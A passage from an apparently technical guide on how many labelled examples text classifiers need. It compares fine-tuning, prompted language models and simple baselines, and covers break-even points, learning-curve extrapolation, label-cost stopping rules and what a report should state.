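| 2,000 | 2,000 from one | 500 from each |

Comparing rows shows the effect of more examples, and comparing columns shows the effect of more sources. Single-source models should be trained for each of the five sources, because the result could otherwise depend on which source was picked. Since each single-source model can be tested on the other four sources, the full design takes 20 models, not counting repeated runs.

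If the comparison shows that the model relies on a shortcut, a small training set is easier to fix than a large one. Raising the share of exceptions to the shortcut from 5% to 20% means adding about 94 exceptions to a set of 500 examples, but about 940 to a set of 5,000.

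## Deciding how many examples to label

Before buying labels, a team should test how well a prompted model or a simple classifier does with few or no labels, because that may already be good enough. If it isn't, a pilot of several hundred examples gives a rough idea of how much the next batch would help. A pilot can't reliably predict the accuracy that many more labels would give, so it is safer to label in batches and stop when another point of accuracy costs more than it is worth.

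### How many labels it takes to overtake a prompted model

A break-even point is the number of labelled examples at which a fine-tuned model starts to outperform a stated alternative. Pecher and colleagues calculated two of them for each comparison. The first is the training-set size beyond which the fine-tuned encoder has the higher mean score. The second also allows for variation between runs, and requires

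$$\mu_F - s_F > \mu_R + s_R.$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of macro-F1 over repeated runs, $F$ is the fine-tuned encoder, and $R$ is the rival model. Each cell below gives the first point and then the second. The rivals are a model given only instructions, a model given instructions and solved examples in its prompt, and an instruction-tuned model that has itself been trained on the labels.

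| Dataset | Instructions only | With solved examples | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 40 / 60 | 300 / 800 | 2,500 / never |
| TREC (6 question types) | 30 / 50 | 250 / 600 | 200 / 900 |
| SNIPS (7 voice requests) | 30 / 40 | 50 / never | 40 / never |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 40 / 40 | 50 / 100 | 100 / 500 |
| SST2 (film-review sentiment) | 350 / 900 | 9,000 / 20,000 | 20,000 / never |
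| MRPC (same meaning or not) | 350 / 500 | 375 / 700 | 750 / 1,750 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 350 / 700 | 500 / never | 1,800 / never |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 4,250 / 6,000 | 5,000 / never | 5,000 / 7,500 |

In the study, about 100 labels are enough on average, but in its table the number needed to first match instructions alone has a mean of 680 and a median of 195. The table compares the best model of each kind, whereas the 100-label average presumably also includes weaker models. The individual figures range from 30 to 4,250, so an average is of little use for planning.

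Even at the second break-even point, a single fine-tuned run has an 8 to 16% chance of scoring below a single run of the rival, assuming that scores are normally distributed and runs are independent. More repeats wouldn't lower this point, because $s$ measures the spread of single runs, not the uncertainty of the mean. The second point therefore suits a team that will train one model and use it. A team that can train several models and pick the best on validation examples can plan with a number closer to the first point.

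Both points are probably too low for today's prompted models, because none of those tested is newer than July 2024. Pecher and colleagues also used the same prompt for every prompted model, one developed on Mistral-7B.

### What 500 labels add to a typed decision model

The commercial model Jev is a typed decision model, which takes an input and one or more questions with fixed answer types and returns a probability for every possible answer. A question can ask for a choice among named options, a level on a scale, or a yes or no answer. The user writes the questions and doesn't need to train anything.

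Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested how often such a model can replace a published classifier. They took 24 language-processing papers, put Jev in place of each paper's own method, and kept the paper's test data and metric wherever they could. Without any labels, Jev matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of 46 test sets, counting a deficit of up to 0.5 points as a match. It did so on all 8 where the paper's method had not been trained on the paper's labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had. (Šuppa and Kopčan chose 15 of the 24 papers as likely hard cases, so these shares don't apply to classification tasks in general.)

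The most common reason for a shortfall was a labelling rule that isn't clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev followed the name's literal meaning and gave that label to 85 test posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. Adding such rules to the question raised scores by an average of 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). Anyone with written labelling guidelines can try this before labelling more data, though the rules tested here came from a search that had already used labels.

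Šuppa and Kopčan then tried several ways of using 500 training labels. They worked with 13 tasks on which the prompted model had fallen short, and measured the share of the gap that each method closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{prompted score}}{\text{paper's score} - \text{prompted score}}.$$

The ranges below come from their results for the individual tasks.

| Method | Median gap closed | Range over 13 tasks | Tasks where it matched the paper's method |
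|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, probabilities adjusted | 23% | -3 to 68% | 0 |
| Jev, adjusted and with optimised questions | 72% | 32 to 107% | 3 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | -164 to 116% | 3 |
| LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 58 to 171% | 6 |

A language model rewrote the questions over several rounds to optimise them, and a small logistic regression turned Jev's answers into labels. The median cost of a search was $1.66. Šuppa and Kopčan count 876 to 1,500 labels for the search, including 376 to 1,000 validation labels that it used to choose the final questions. The encoders and the LoRA models used the same validation labels. Even at 10 cents each, 876 labels would cost about $88, over 50 times as much as the median search.

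The results varied a lot between tasks, which the medians don't show. On a task about the order of events in news stories, the encoder scored 30.8 because fine-tuning was unstable, while Jev scored 54.3 from a prompt. The LoRA model gained 53 points on one essay-scoring task, which closed 97% of the gap, and 4 points on sorting scientific abstracts, which closed 105%. On a task about what a passage implies, it stayed 6.5 points short of the paper's method. Three of the 13 tasks score the same essays on different criteria, and each LoRA result comes from a single seed. The 72% for optimised questions has a 95% interval of 41 to 97%, so its lead over the encoder's 59% isn't reliable.

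The 97% also doesn't show that 500 labels are worth nearly as much as a full training set, because the models differed. Šuppa and Kopčan trained Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-weight model from 2026, on 500 labels, while the papers trained other models on their full training sets. Part of the result may come from the better model. Training Qwen3.8-27B on the full sets too would show what the remaining labels add.

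With the optimised questions fixed, refitting the logistic regression on 100 labels instead of 400 lowered the median gap closed from 75% to 61%. A team with only 100 labels shouldn't expect 61%, because the search had already used the full set of labels to find those questions, and some of the questions also showed Jev labelled examples. On the seven tasks without such examples, the median fell from 57% to 10%.

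### Simple classifiers as a second check

A logistic regression on word counts takes seconds to train, so it should be in every comparison. It can also express the advantage of fine-tuning in labels. Khan and Misri estimated how many examples their logistic regression needed to match the ticket classifier Laya:

| Laya's training examples | Laya's accuracy (%) | Examples the logistic regression needs | Ratio |
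|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 74.3 | 728 | 5.1 |
| 564 | 79.8 | 1,182 | 2.1 |
| 1,413 | 84.8 | 2,062 | 1.5 |

Laya's 21.1-point lead with 143 examples was therefore worth nearly 600 labels. With the full pool, the lead almost disappeared, so a team that already has a few thousand labels of this kind may gain nothing from fine-tuning, at least on texts from the same source.

Changing the model can also take less work than labelling more data. On multilingual routing, where the logistic regression overtook Laya, Khan and Misri's fitted curve suggests that Laya would need about 1.8 times as many examples to gain 2 points.

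A stronger baseline replaces word counts with embeddings from a pretrained model whose weights stay fixed. Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, trained a logistic regression on embeddings from MiniLM, a small encoder. With five examples per class, it reached 87.1% accuracy on the 150 classes of CLINC150 (750 labels) and 79.7% on 77 kinds of banking request (385 labels), but only 47.2% on TREC's six question types (30 labels). Simple baselines need tuning too. An earlier version of Qu's experiment left the weight penalty at its default strength, which lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

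With very few labelled examples, putting them in a prompt may work better than training on them. On TREC and AG News, Qu found that a prompted model with 3 billion weights beat two fine-tuning methods at two or three examples per class. By ten per class, at least one fine-tuned model had caught up on each dataset. A stronger prompted model would probably stay ahead up to a larger number of examples.

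The best simple method depends on the task. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites one study in which a logistic regression on embeddings, trained on 189 examples, beat every prompted model. In another study, on customer-service requests, the best prompted models scored about 8 F1 points higher than a classifier trained on embeddings. But the classifier was 56 times faster, and sending only its uncertain cases to a language model nearly matched the accuracy of the language model alone, with half the delay. Combining the two this way may remove the need for more labels.

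### When test labels are scarce too

Prompting a model needs no training labels, but finding out whether it works does need test labels. Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper, calculated how uncertain an observed accuracy of 75% would be:

| Labelled test examples | Width of the 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 36 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 18 |
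| 250 | 11 |

A team with enough labels to trust a prompted model's score may also have enough to train a competing classifier. Buckmann and Hill trained such classifiers on 17 tasks with two to four classes, such as sentiment in financial news and irony in tweets. They put each text into a prompt, took the 4,096 numbers that Llama 2 7B computes just before it answers, and trained a logistic regression on them with a penalty on large weights. Measured on a large test set, the regression's average accuracy was 69% with 10 training examples, 80% with 100 and 82% with 250. GPT-4 averaged 77% without training. The regression overtook GPT-4 with 67 or fewer examples per class on nine of the 17 tasks, but never overtook it on four others.

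Buckmann and Hill then repeated the comparison with at most 400 labels in total. They used cross-validation, splitting the labels into up to 20 parts that took turns as the test set, so each label served for both training and testing, but never for both in the same model. GPT-4 needs no training, so they scored it on all the labels.

They drew 250 different samples at each size and named a winner only when the middle 90% of the differences all favoured the same method. GPT-4 won at one or more sizes on three tasks, and the regression was the winner on seven by the largest size. On at least seven tasks, then, neither method clearly won. It makes sense for a team with 100 labels to run both methods and, if the scores are close, choose by cost, speed or privacy.

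The comparison dates from late 2023, when GPT-4 was a leading model. A current model would probably win more often, but the interval widths would be the same. In cross-validation, too, related texts belong in the same part, and the part used for testing must not influence the settings.

### Fitting a curve to a pilot

If the alternatives aren't good enough, the next step is to train on several nested subsets of the pilot data and fit a curve to the results. The usual form is

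$$\text{error}(n) = e + a\,n^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The error $e$ would remain with unlimited data, so the accuracy plateau is $1 - e$. The second term is the reducible error, and $b$ sets how fast it falls. Doubling the data multiplies the reducible error by $2^{-b}$.

Khan and Misri's best fit has $b = 0.25$, so each doubling of the labelled data multiplies the reducible error by $2^{-0.25} = 0.84$, a 16% reduction. With the full pool, the error is about 13%, and nearly all of it is reducible according to the fit. Doubling the pool should therefore raise accuracy by about 0.16 × 13, or 2 points. Halving the reducible error would take $2^{1/0.25} = 16$ times as much data.

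The fit is much less reliable for the plateau, which it estimates at 99.9%, with an interval of 97.8 to 100.0%. That estimate is too high, because Khan and Misri's check of the test labels puts the ceiling near 97%. The interval is misleadingly narrow because its calculation assumes that the curve has this form.

Curves with other plateaus fit the same seven average accuracies almost as well. In the table, the typical miss is the root-mean-square distance between each curve and those averages. The forecasts on the right of the table come from refitting the curve with each plateau.

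| Plateau | $b$ | Typical miss (points) | Gain from doubling the pool (points) | Examples for 90% accuracy | Examples for 92% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9%, best fit | 0.25 | 1.19 | 2.1 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| 96%, fixed | 0.30 | 1.28 | 1.8 | 13,000 | 50,000 |
| 94%, fixed | 0.35 | 1.34 | 1.6 | 17,000 | 125,000 |

The curves fit the data almost equally well, and a single run has a sampling error of about 1 point, so we can't tell from the data which plateau is right. Their forecasts for the next doubling differ by only half a point, but their estimates of how many examples are needed to reach 92% accuracy differ sixfold.

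Where a curve flattens, a small error in predicted accuracy causes a large error in the estimated number of examples. Even on the best-fitting curve, aiming for 93% instead of 92% takes about 70% more data. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) found the same problem in computer vision, where curves that fitted the measured scores well didn't on their own give good estimates of the data required. Adding a tuned correction factor and collecting data in several rounds improved the estimates significantly. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) also describes the accuracy of these extrapolations as variable.

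Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* They fitted curves to pilots with at most 50 positive chest X-rays for each of 21 conditions, and concluded that the early slope accurately predicts final performance. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive X-ray above a random negative one.

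The study's own forecasts are a reason for caution. The predicted number of positive examples needed for a score of 0.90 ranged from 8 to over a million, depending on the condition and the model. For collapsed lung tissue, the fit for one model predicted that 67 would be enough, but the model reached only 0.81 with all the training data. Collapsed lung tissue is a common finding, so that data probably included far more than 67 cases. The fitting procedure also assumed that scores would level off no lower than 0.80, although many of the measured scores were below that.

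A simple check is to fit the curve without the largest sizes and see how well it predicts them. A curve fitted to Khan and Misri's four smallest sizes, up to 987 examples, predicts about 85.3% accuracy for the full pool, compared with a measured 86.9%. An error of 1.6 points is tolerable for deciding on the next batch, but it is nearly as large as the gain expected from another doubling.

### When to stop labelling

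The fit is most useful for predicting the next doubling of the labelled set, so a stopping rule should cover only that doubling. To apply the rule, the team must set the price of a label and the value of a percentage point of accuracy before seeing the results.

Suppose a label costs $0.50. Khan and Misri's best-fitting curve then gives these costs:

| Labels so far | Labels after doubling | Predicted gain (points) | New labels per point | Cost per point |
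|---|---|---|---|---|
| 564 | 1,128 | 3.1 | 180 | $90 |
| 1,413 | 2,826 | 2.5 | 580 | $290 |
| 2,818 | 5,636 | 2.1 | 1,370 | $680 |
| 5,636 | 11,272 | 1.7 | 3,250 | $1,620 |

Each doubling of the number of labels multiplies the cost per point by $2^{1+b}$, which is about 2.4 here. If the company handles 100,000 tickets over the life of the classifier and a wrong answer costs it $1, a point of accuracy is worth $1,000. It should go from 2,818 labels to 5,636, then stop unless new results change the forecast. If the plateau is assumed to be 94% instead, the last two costs rise to about $860 and $2,210, but the decision stays the same. The rule can therefore work even when the plateau is unknown.

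In practice, the procedure is:

1. Label a random test set and a pilot set. Put the test set aside.
2. Compare a prompted model, a simple classifier and a fine-tuned model on validation examples. Stop here if one of the first two meets the target.
3. Train the fine-tuned model on several nested subsets, with repeated draws, and fit the curve with two or three plausible plateaus.
4. Predict the gain from the next batch, which should at most double the data. Buy it if the cost per point is acceptable even with the lowest plateau.
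5. If the plateaus lead to different decisions, buy a smaller batch and refit. Stop when a point costs too much even with the highest plateau.
6. Score the final model once on the test set.

One batch without visible improvement isn't enough reason to stop labelling. With 1,000 validation examples, chance alone can hide a gain of 2 points, so the decision should rest on the whole fitted curve. Chance can also inflate a score, so a team that checks after every batch and stops at the first score above its target will often stop on a lucky one. The final test therefore needs fresh examples.

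If one model handles several tasks, the team should estimate the gain separately for each. Khan and Misri's fits predict that 100 more examples would add 1.2 points on JSON tickets, with an interval of 0.7 to 1.6, but only 0.2 on support topics. The pilot was too small to give reliable estimates for other tasks. On urgency, for example, gaining 2 points might take 1.8 times the current data, or no amount might be enough.

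The price of a label should include the cost of finding the example, which can be most of the total when a class is rare. In that case, checking existing labels may be a better use of the next $500 than labelling new examples, especially if labellers often confuse the same two classes.

### What a report should state

Someone reading a claim that a certain number of examples is enough needs the following information to judge it:

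- the number of labels used for training, validation and testing, and the number of texts people read to find them
- who labelled each set, how the examples were chosen, and how many belong to each class at every size
- the source of the test set, and the method used to find overlap with the training data
- the number of updates at each size, and how the settings were chosen
- the number of training-set draws and seeds, with every score and any failed runs
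- the alternatives tested, including the exact prompt and model version, and the effort spent on tuning them
- the difference in performance with its interval, and the equivalence margin if the claim is "as good as"
- the results on at least one other source, or a statement that nobody tested one
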